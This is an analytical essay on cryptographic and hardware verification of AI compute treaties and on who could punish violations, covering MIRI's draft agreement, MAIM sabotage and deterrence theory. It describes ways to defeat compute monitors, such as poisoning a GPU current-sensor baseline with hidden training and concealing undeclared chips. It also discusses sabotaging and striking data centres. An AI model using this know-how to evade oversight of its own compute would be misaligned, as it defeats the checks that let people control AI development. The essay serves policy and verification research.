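# Detecting and punishing violations under cryptographically verified AI governance

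## What cryptographic checks on AI can show

AI verification means checking whether a company or state that builds AI keeps to the rules it has accepted. Such rules may cap the size of a training run (the long computation that turns data into a working AI model), require safety tests before release, or forbid certain uses. Ordinary inspectors could check many of these rules, but the work would bring them close to commercial and military secrets, namely the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), training data and code. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for checks that reveal less, using cryptography and devices in or around the chips. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds such tools, took up the appeal in *AI Verification is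 needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

A cryptographic check can reveal that a rule was broken, but it cannot impose a fine or shut down a data centre that the host country wants to keep open. Who could do those things is a separate problem, and how to solve it depends on what the checks can show.

### Why the checks start with chips

Anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can easily copy it, but chips are physical objects, and few firms can make the advanced ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators focus on compute, the chips and processing time behind AI. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a lot of power, governments can deny access to the chips, and compute can be counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Chips are also easier to control because few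 companies supply what is needed to make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) counts three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. But the developer supplies the compute figure, and Ansari found no independent technical means of checking such figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a developer could prove beyond doubt that a run stayed under the cap and still have built something harmful.

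In the literature, the prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks it. A prover that obeys the rules wants to show this without revealing its model weights or the layout of its military computing to a rival. The verifier wants evidence that doesn't depend on the prover's honesty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Under a treaty, each state would be both prover and verifier. Narrow claims ease the tradeoff. Amodo's examples include "this compute is only being used for inference" (running a finished model rather than training one) and the claim that the model in service is a particular one that has passed certain tests.

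### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer cannot later match it to different ones. The developer can then prove statements about that model, and has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

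The technique now works for inference on large models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which proves that a committed model produced a given response, and named checking AI pacing rules as a possible use. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports a test on a 400-billion-parameter model at 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. At that rate, proving one response in a hundred nearly doubles a provider's computing bill, and proving one in a thousand adds 7 to 10 per cent. Providers could probably afford random spot checks, but not proofs of every response.

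Training is harder to verify, because a full proof would have to cover every update to the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes of proving for each training step of an old image-recognition network, and they call the same approach impractical for large language models. Their own method tests the finished model. The auditor fixes a measure and a passing range, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test text, so the developer cannot tune the model to it. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. For the operations they measured, proving took 131 seconds on a 13-billion-parameter model.

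The computation required does not grow with the length of training, so the method is fast. For the same reason, it is of little use for enforcing a compute cap, because the proof does not show how many operations went into the model or what else the developer trained that month.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that zero-knowledge verification is impossible in general for claims whose truth depends on an outside source, such as an expert's judgement or a laboratory test, even if the verifier has plenty of time. The proof uses a huge table of random bits. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, but keeps secret which one. A cheating prover can pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros, and send exactly the messages an honest prover would send. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking up an entry in that row, so it has to know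 which row the prover is keeping secret.

The outside source can solve this problem by signing its answers, so that the prover can prove it holds valid signatures for them. A safety test that depends on human graders could then stay private, but the verifier would have to trust the graders and whoever keeps their signing keys.

### Attestation

Attestation relies on the chip to report what code it is running. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, then signs a report identifying the code it is running. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner cannot read. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the commercial version, in which a customer compares the signed report with the published fingerprint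 of public source code before sending a prompt, and public logs let auditors check later what ran on a given day.

Attested inference is further into ordinary use than the other cryptographic tools. Several small providers sell it as private inference, and OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it. The record so far is mixed. After a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, the marketplace OpenRouter cut off three providers, apparently including one that runs only attested inference. A valid certificate identifies the code on the machine, but it doesn't show whether that code or the system around it has security flaws.

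Treaty verification needs stronger protection than a cloud customer needs against a snooping provider, because a government could have the chips in its own laboratory and years to work on them. Ansari lists repeated breaks of Intel's earlier enclaves and says attestation for this purpose still needs research. He adds that the sealed environments on Nvidia's chips did not extend across many chips at once, though he takes this from an older source, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested a fix for its next generation. He proposes a chip that shows when somebody has opened it, much as seals do in nuclear inspection, which is a more modest standard than a chip nobody can open.

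### Replaying the training log

In a third method, the prover keeps records of training and the verifier repeats part of it. During training, the chips save the weights at intervals, along with a record of which data came next, and send the verifier a fingerprint of each snapshot. Later, the verifier picks a random stretch of training, reruns it from the saved snapshot with the same data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot. Faking a training history that passes this check is meant to take more effort than it is worth.

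The repeated computation has to run on a computer that both sides trust, because the prover will not send its weights to the verifier's machines and the verifier will not trust results from the prover's. Yonadav Shavit, who adapted recomputation to regulation in 2023, proposed using a neutral cluster, and Harack and colleagues build one of their main schemes around a mutually verified data centre of this kind, which does not yet exist. Ansari rates the method as needing research, since nobody has a training-log protocol that is both efficient and provably secure. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data that a prover has designed to fool a partial replay as an open problem. By mid-2026 Amodo was building a pilot that combined recomputation with network monitoring on one rack of Nvidia H200s.

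### Devices attached to the chips

The remaining tools don't require trust in the chip or its software. A network tap copies the traffic between chips, and an analogue sensor measures a physical quantity such as electric current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, as raw evidence that no undeclared work ran there. Sensors allow a cruder check. If the declared jobs account for only 60 per cent of the computing that the power draw implies, the operator needs to explain the rest.

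The best numbers come from Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. He then fitted a statistical model only to idling and inference, the permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. Run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

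Kimpson also found a way to defeat the monitor. The verifier has to record samples of permitted work on the operator's own chip, and the operator can slip some training into that session. Eighteen contaminated windows, added to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero, and the verifier saw no sign of a problem. The experiment used one chip, a model of 168 million parameters (tiny by current standards) and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The result is strong for a first test, but the test was far from the scale of a data hall with 50,000 chips.

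Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation but probably could after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong blogger who disclaims expertise, reached a compatible view in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, posted on 1 December 2026. The post argues that a training pause agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the newer tools would let the data centres reopen. Testing has begun. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to break the verification mechanisms and publishes both its failures and its successes.

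### The chips nobody declared

None of the tools above can detect a hidden data centre, because its operator never submits a proof to check. Better engineering will not remove this limit. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of compute are what the prover says they are, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Finding hidden data centres is part of the second job. Undeclared hardware is fully outside the scope of the cluster-recording scheme.

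Inspectors can notice a missing proof only if they know that the chips exist, so the first defence is to count the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Known smaller buyers own some of the rest, but perhaps a million chips still have no known owner, and knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. New chips are easier to track because inspectors could follow each one from the factory. If that worked, only the chips already in circulation when an agreement began would remain a problem.

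Searching for buildings can find data centres only above a certain size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is hiding anything. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

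How much this matters depends on where the rule sets its limit. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. A thousand of them would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Other proposals set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, which would take ten thousand chips nearly eight years. Satellites can help police the higher cap, but a developer could break the lower one in a building that no satellite would pick out.

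Below that size, the verifier depends on people. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit sources, and employees can report what their employer is doing. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among the options closest to ready, but acknowledge that nobody knows how well these would work against a small, loyal group.

### From signal to sanction

Between the first hint of a violation and any consequence lie five steps:

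1. **Signal:** an observation that does not fit compliance, such as a missing proof, a sensor alarm or a tip.
2. **Finding:** a conclusion that somebody broke a rule.
3. **Attribution:** establishing who is responsible.
4. **Decision:** a choice, by someone with the authority to make it, to respond in a particular way.
5. **Penalty:** imposing a cost on the violator, or stopping the violation.

Most technical work stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say they don't specify what follows detection or what would make it a deterrent.

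A hypothetical case shows the limits of these tools. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A company in a member state declares a data centre of 20,000 chips and sends every proof on time. It also keeps 4,000 undeclared H100s in a former cold store, enough to pass the limit in about a week. The site draws 4 megawatts, too little for the satellite classifier to detect. Its electricity use is high and flat all day, as a working cold store's would be.

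The chip register gives the first signal, before an electrician calls the whistleblower line. It shows that four thousand chips left the factory and have never sent an attestation from a declared site. The company cannot hide this gap by having its declared chips sign for the missing ones. The gap might still be a lost shipment, though, and it would be hard to notice in a register with many others like it.

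Inspectors enter the site and match the keys in the chips to the register. If the training logs survive, a replay on the neutral cluster can establish what the company ran without revealing the weights to a rival. If the company has wiped the logs, inspectors can establish only the maximum computation it could have done, which is the number of chips multiplied by the days they could have run. If the company refuses entry, the treaty can treat the refusal itself as a violation, an option Baker and colleagues take from nuclear practice. In each case, the finding is better supported than a contested intelligence report would be.

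The evidence of who was responsible is less complete. The register lists the first buyer, a trading firm in a third country that has since dissolved. Signed sales records, where they exist, identify the next owner. Investigators need bank records and witnesses to establish whether the company's board knew and whether a ministry was paying the electricity bill. The answers matter because if the company hid its activity from its government, it committed a crime at home, but if it was working for its government, the state is in breach of the treaty.

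Cryptography doesn't help governments decide whether to punish a violation once it has been proven. A prosecutor may hesitate to charge the country's only serious AI firm. Other members of an international agreement may need that country's vote on another issue, or may be hiding violations of their own. Even a perfect proof doesn't give any of them a reason to act that outweighs these concerns.

Punishing a violation requires someone who can cut the power, seize the chips or stop the next shipment, even if the violator resists. The American strategist Fred Iklé made the same point about arms control in 1961, when he asked what would come after detection. Chips that stop working without a regularly renewed operating licence would build part of the penalty into the hardware, but people would still have to decide when to withhold the licence.

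### Counting who can punish

Two questions measure how concentrated that power is. How many actors can punish alone? And how many can block punishment? Enforcement is centralised when very few can punish, or when very few hold a veto. Where nobody can punish alone, the smallest group that can do so together takes the place of the first number. The two answers can differ widely, as a treaty with thirty members shows:

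| Arrangement | Can punish alone | Can block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any member may cut off trade with a violator | 30 | 0 |
| One member makes all the chips and may stop selling them | 1 | 1 |
| A council votes by majority, and five members hold vetoes | 0 | 5 |
| All thirty members must agree | 0 | 30 |

Who can punish a violation also depends on who is behind it. If the cold store belongs to a company that deceived its own government, that government can punish the company alone, using its own police and courts, and outsiders would struggle to stop it. If the government is behind the site, it can block any punishment at home, so only outsiders with enough leverage over it can punish the violation.

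Baker and colleagues worry that a verification system that can also disable chips would concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If every party must consent, none can misuse the system alone, but any of them can protect a violator by withholding consent.

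## The case that punishment needs a few powerful states

In 1960 the debate over arms control, especially over a proposed ban on nuclear tests, centred on how to detect cheating. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research institute RAND, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it also fears that the consequences would outweigh its gains. A year later, in an article that Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, he wrote that a state will cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". It can discourage a reaction by threatening to hit back, circumvent an embargo by buying elsewhere, or absorb the cost. All three are easier when the countries reacting are weak.

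Iklé had little faith in the milder reactions. He thought world opinion would not hurt a violator for long, because people forget. Economic and political sanctions would worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more. He doubted sanctions would work without military measures behind them.

Iklé divided the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, if one side tests bombs in secret, the other starts testing too. If that is the only response, a country has nothing to lose by trying to cheat, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures leave the cheater worse off than if it had complied, and Iklé expected them to deter far better.

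Let G be what a violator gains by cheating undisturbed, and p the chance that others both detect the violation and respond. If the response only restores the balance, cheating is worth (1 − p)G on average, which is positive unless p is 1. If the response also inflicts a loss L, cheating leaves the violator worse off on average once L exceeds G(1 − p)/p. At p = 0.9, any loss above one-ninth of the gain is enough. But suppose inspectors detect nine violations in ten and governments respond to only one in five of those. Then p is 0.18, and the loss has to exceed about four and a half times the gain. Even with perfect detection, it would have to exceed four times the gain.

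Iklé's punishment for cheating was a long military build-up by the injured side, which would treat the cheater as a likely aggressor. He warned that this required a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a more intense arms race. The case for a few strong enforcers starts here, because few states could make that sacrifice against a major power.

### Enforcers of last resort

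Forty years later, Roberts found that the problem of the determined cheat had hardly changed, even though the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own inspectors and complaint procedures. When a treaty's own bodies and the most interested states cannot resolve a violation, the case goes to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members can authorise force and can each veto it.

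Roberts gives a good reason why enforcement tends to fall to the major powers. Most members of a large treaty are in no danger from any particular violation. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's weapons. States that are disappointed by a violation but not threatened by it will not sacrifice much to punish it, so enforcement depends on the few states that have interests in many regions and forces that can reach them.

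He was much less sure that those states would enforce these treaties. The permanent members had split over Iraq and North Korea, and the main alternative he saw was the United States acting alone. That might reassure its allies, but it would increase Russian and Chinese resistance and make the next coalition harder to assemble. His article therefore gives more support to the claim that only the major powers can enforce the treaties than to the claim that they will.

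### The draft superintelligence agreement

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies this view to AI. It would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The governing body, an Executive Council, starts with the United States and China and can admit other members later. Active decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body that tracks chips and proposes detailed rules. Large training runs under the compute cap need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. The technical body must also give the US and Chinese governments everything it learns, unfiltered, so that each can check compliance for itself.

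If the Council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. But under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if it has credible evidence that a state or a private group, inside or outside the agreement, is breaking the rules in pursuit of superintelligence or is about to. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, except in an emergency. After that, the party may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

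The draft limits this right. The acting party must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change, and other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The Council reviews each action afterwards, and in an online variant of the text, *Article XII*, it also reports to a Conference of the Parties. Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements usually leave such threats implicit, and that writing them down makes the deterrent clearer and its misuse less likely.

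MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that some governments and companies will want superintelligence too much for any threat to deter them, so the coalition has to be able to defeat their projects. It compares the agreement to a wartime alliance between rivals, like the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler.

### Who could use Article XII

Few members could in practice punish a violation alone, although every member has the right to and nobody can block it in advance. Suppose the host government is behind the cold store with its 4,000 undeclared chips. A party that wants to act first needs evidence. The United States and China would have the chip register and every inspection result, while other members would have their own intelligence and whatever the Council thought appropriate to share. The party then needs a way to attack the building, with malware or missiles.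 Finally, it must be able to withstand the host's response, because a government that has just broken the agreement may well ignore its promise not to retaliate.

How many states could punish a violation depends on the violator. One of the draft's precedents, Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, shows that a regional power can sometimes act without a superpower's bombers, though the United States followed nine days later with strikes on targets that included the enrichment plant at Fordow. Against a nuclear-armed state, probably only the United States, China and perhaps Russia could act. If the violator were the United States or China, the obvious enforcer would be the other, which would risk nuclear war by acting.

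The review after a Protective Action favours the same two states, because the consensus rule makes no exception for a Council member whose own conduct is under review. If a smaller member carries out an unjustified strike, Washington and Beijing can agree to penalise it, but either can veto a finding against itself. The veto, which protects the accused when the Council is considering a penalty, protects the state that struck when the Council is reviewing a Protective Action.

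### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty body. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because the system would endanger everyone if the state lost control of it and could let the state dominate the others if it kept control. They conclude that rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

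Their ladder of escalation starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders degrade a training run or make chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. They think a developer would struggle to escape these measures by building underground, which could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would still leave the site open to insiders and hackers.

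This standoff exists once rivals recognise that their projects are all vulnerable, but keeping it stable takes more, including verification. The threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and inspections help it spare data centres that only serve consumers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would report little more than whether a site is building a dangerous new model, along with off-switches that rivals control jointly. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that states will not rush to adopt verification without a strong cause. On this account, coercion comes first, and developers offer privacy-preserving proofs to avoid being attacked.

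MAIM and the draft agreement leave the use of force to much the same governments. But the draft sets a compute cap that everyone knows in advance and requires an attacker to explain itself in public. Under MAIM, each rival decides for itself what is intolerable, and covert sabotage is much less useful once the saboteur explains it. MAIM's one advantage over a council is that no vote can protect a violator.

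The full argument for relying on a few powerful states has four premises:

1. Detection deters only if the violator expects to end up worse off than if it had complied.
2. Against a determined state, only force or the threat of it can impose that loss.
3. Few states can use force against a capable violator and withstand the response.
4. Those states will be willing to use it, and the violator will believe that they are.

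Iklé's reasoning makes the first premise hard to dispute. The third is plausible for strong violators, but it implies that few or no others could punish the enforcers themselves. The need for force and the willingness to use it are more doubtful.

### Must the penalty be force?

Iklé proposed rearmament as the punishment, so his argument is not enough to justify air strikes. The nearest equivalent under an AI agreement would be for the other members to resume the training they had given up. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody will see that as repeating the violation, which helps explain why MIRI's draft turns to sabotage and strikes instead.

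Some historical evidence supports using or threatening force against violators. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four long disputes over violations, involving Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, a Soviet radar, Iraq and North Korea. They conclude from three of them that the threat of military action may be the most effective inducement when a government is set on cheating. But the threat of occupation, which worked on Germany in the short term, may have deepened German resentment of the treaty, and an invasion settled the dispute with Iraq at what they call an enormous price.

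The Soviet case ended without force. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Two American administrations rejected every Soviet compromise, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy the radar. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence, though they add that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without the change of leadership. Sanctions may have helped in the North Korean case. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States, thought they were instrumental in bringing the country's leaders to a deal.

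The Krasnoyarsk dispute was also the only one of the four between just two states, and Koch and colleagues infer that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce. That would favour a two-member Council, but one success is weak evidence. Because they chose only cases in which somebody cheated, their study also cannot show how often threats deter cheating.

Their most useful finding for AI is that in three of the four disputes, the violator generally cared much more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. They suspect that stakes and resolve matter more than any other factor. MIRI and Hendrycks and colleagues have an answer to this, which is that a superintelligence built by one state would threaten the enforcers' own survival. That answer works only if leaders believe it, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese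 government was worried enough to agree to a halt. It also covers only the gravest violations, since it is hard to imagine any government bombing a data centre over a skipped safety test.

Sabotage may be a weak punishment even where states are willing to use it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having a rival wreck it. In Iklé's terms, sabotage is restorative. A government that expects to lose its project either way may as well try to finish it.

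Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Escalating sabotage would slow the project and signal that worse could follow. The developer would have to spend heavily on protection, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. They also doubt that a government would press on at any cost. They mostly defend sabotage as a way to delay a project, which is a more modest claim than deterrence. How severely sabotage punishes a state also depends on the method. A corrupted training run wastes months of computing, while a missile destroys billions of dollars' worth of hardware that a compliant state would still own. The attacks that best meet Iklé's standard are therefore also the most likely to start a war.

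### Can anyone punish the enforcers?

The Security Council's record on this is not encouraging. Roberts noted doubts about Russia's compliance with the chemical and biological weapons treaties and about China's compliance with its biological and nuclear commitments. The United States had spent more than two years in formal breach of the chemical weapons treaty because it had not passed the laws the treaty required. All three could veto any Council action against themselves.

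MIRI's draft has the same weakness with fewer veto holders. The United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. Each restrains the other, because each has its own intelligence service and its own right to take Protective Actions. Two rivals watching each other are safer than a single enforcer, at least until they find a common interest. Together they appoint the official who can exempt projects from the compute cap, and no other member votes on the appointment.

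Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their scheme would enable authoritarian rule by arguing that, without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reason to prefer their agreement to none, but a weaker reason to prefer two vetoes to a broader arrangement. Adding Council members would not easily fix the problem, since each new member would also have a veto.

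Under MAIM, no state is immune from sabotage on procedural grounds, but a state can gain immunity by protecting its data centres well enough or convincingly threatening nuclear retaliation. A state without missiles or skilled hackers can be sabotaged but cannot sabotage others in return. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

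### Does the threat invite escalation?

An enforcer has to deter the violator without being deterred by the threat of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think this is the biggest problem with the doctrine of mutual sabotage. In 2018 the US government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China planned to sabotage an American AI project, it would have to take that possibility seriously, and it might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. The United States could make that choice more likely by hardening its data centres and promising massive retaliation.

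Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM lacks the clear lines of nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves by small steps, and no single step obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a natural line exists where AI systems take over AI research completely and start designing their successors. They add that a threat can deter without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They did not say how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid.

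But if a vague American threat is enough to protect the power grid, it may also be enough to protect American data centres from sabotage, as Wildeford and Delaney fear. Hendrycks and Khoja need vague threats to work when the saboteur makes them but not when its target does. They could reply that a state facing domination would accept risks it would never take to damage a power grid. But that depends on how certain its leaders are that domination is coming, and they may have little evidence.

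Poor visibility makes a mistaken attack more likely. Rehman and his co-authors worry about attacks based on bad intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden advances that rivals cannot see coming. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that retaliation is the core mechanism of MAD but not of MAIM. The LessWrong post *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM encourages miscalculation because it never settles into a Nash equilibrium, where no side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

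Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that an agreed ladder of escalation and regular inspections would make the race less dangerous. This is a fair answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it is less convincing on attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it, because its purpose is to stop the project. But a government that cannot identify its attacker may retaliate against the wrong country, and inspections would do little to prevent that.

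Any plan to stop a project by force also depends on outsiders seeing the danger while they can still prevent it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies this assumption in an earlier proposal that members of an AI agreement be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. A large air force does not help if dangerous progress is invisible until it is too late.

Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja's doctrine instead depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to rivals. The choice also affects treaty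 enforcement, because a data centre that can survive a rival's sabotage can also survive an attempt to punish its owner for breaking the rules.

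## The case that certain detection makes severe punishment unnecessary

Enforcement would be easier to share if light penalties were enough to deter a strong violator, since only a few states may be able to inflict heavy losses on one. Many more governments can levy a fine than can destroy a data centre. Criminologists have argued for more than two centuries that mild punishment deters well when offenders expect to receive it, and cryptographic checks could make violations at declared sites very likely to be detected. But most of the evidence concerns people whom the police can arrest, and a sensor alarm does not ensure that the violator will be punished.

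### Certainty and severity

The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that "the certainty of punishment even if moderate will always make a stronger impression" than a terrible penalty people hope to escape.

In a 1968 model by the American economist Gary Becker, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. To someone indifferent to risk, a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine is as bad as a certain fine of $100,000, so certainty adds no deterrence of its own. The model even favours severity, because inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing. The cheapest policy is therefore to catch few offenders and fine them heavily.

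A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who extended Becker's theory, identified limits to that policy. A court cannot collect more than an offender owns, so once a fine reaches that amount, only a higher chance of punishment adds deterrence. Each added year of prison also deters less than the one before, because people care less about a tenth year in prison, a decade away, than about the first. Doubling the chance of prison therefore deters more than doubling the sentence. Durlauf and Nagin study the same trade-off by holding the expected sentence constant while varying the chance of capture and the length of the sentence, and they treat police and prisons as separate costs.

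### Three chances multiplied together

The earlier formula included only the loss L that punishment adds once the balance is restored. Here it is simpler to use F, a violator's total loss from punishment, including any of the gain G that others take back. If p is again the chance of punishment, a violator loses on average by cheating when F exceeds G/p.

A penalty that is certain to follow a violation need only be larger than the gain, while a penalty with a one-in-ten chance of being imposed has to be more than ten times the gain. Certainty therefore allows milder penalties, but a penalty smaller than the gain will not deter anyone who weighs the expected penalty against the gain, even if it is imposed every time.

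The chance p is the chance of detection, multiplied by the chance of attribution given detection and the chance of sanction given attribution. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, similarly breaks down criminal punishment into the chances of arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentence. The figures below are invented, but the first row could describe a well-monitored site and a group of hesitant governments.

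| Situation | Detection | Attribution | Sanction | Overall chance | Penalty needed (multiple of gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.228 | 4.4 |
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 4.2 |
| Perfect detection and attribution | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Sanction twice as likely | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.456 | 2.2 |
| Hidden site | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 21 |

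Perfect detection would barely reduce the penalty needed, because detection was already close to perfect. Even if inspectors identified every violation and culprit, the penalty would still have to be more than three times the gain from a violation. Doubling the chance of a sanction would halve the penalty needed. On these numbers, an agency should fund a more decisive tribunal rather than better sensors.

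Improving detection is worth much more where detection is poor. At the hidden site, raising the probability of detection from 0.2 to 0.95 would cut the penalty needed from 21 times the gain to 4.4 times. But cryptographic checks help least there.

The best argument for mild penalties is that they are more likely to be imposed. Governments hesitate to impose ruinous penalties, and violators fight them harder, so the size of a penalty affects its probability, although the formula treats the two as independent. If a treaty set the penalty at ten times the gain, and its members would impose it on only one proven violator in ten, the expected penalty would be 0.76 times the gain with detection and attribution as in the first row, so cheating would still be worthwhile. If they set it at twice the gain and imposed it seven times in ten, the expected penalty would be 1.06 times the gain, which is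 just enough to deter.

### What studies of crime have measured

Research on crime broadly supports Beccaria. Nagin's 2013 review for economists, *Deterrence*, found that changes in police presence consistently affect crime, while lengthening already long sentences has a modest effect at most. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US National Institute of Justice, draws on another of Nagin's 2013 essays and calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

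In Florida, penalties rise sharply at 18, when offenders move to adult courts, but Lee and McCrary found no clear drop in offending at that age. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious felony, lowered arrests among people with two strikes by about 20 per cent. The cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. When Sherman and Weisburd instead doubled police patrols at randomly chosen crime hot spots, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 per cent.

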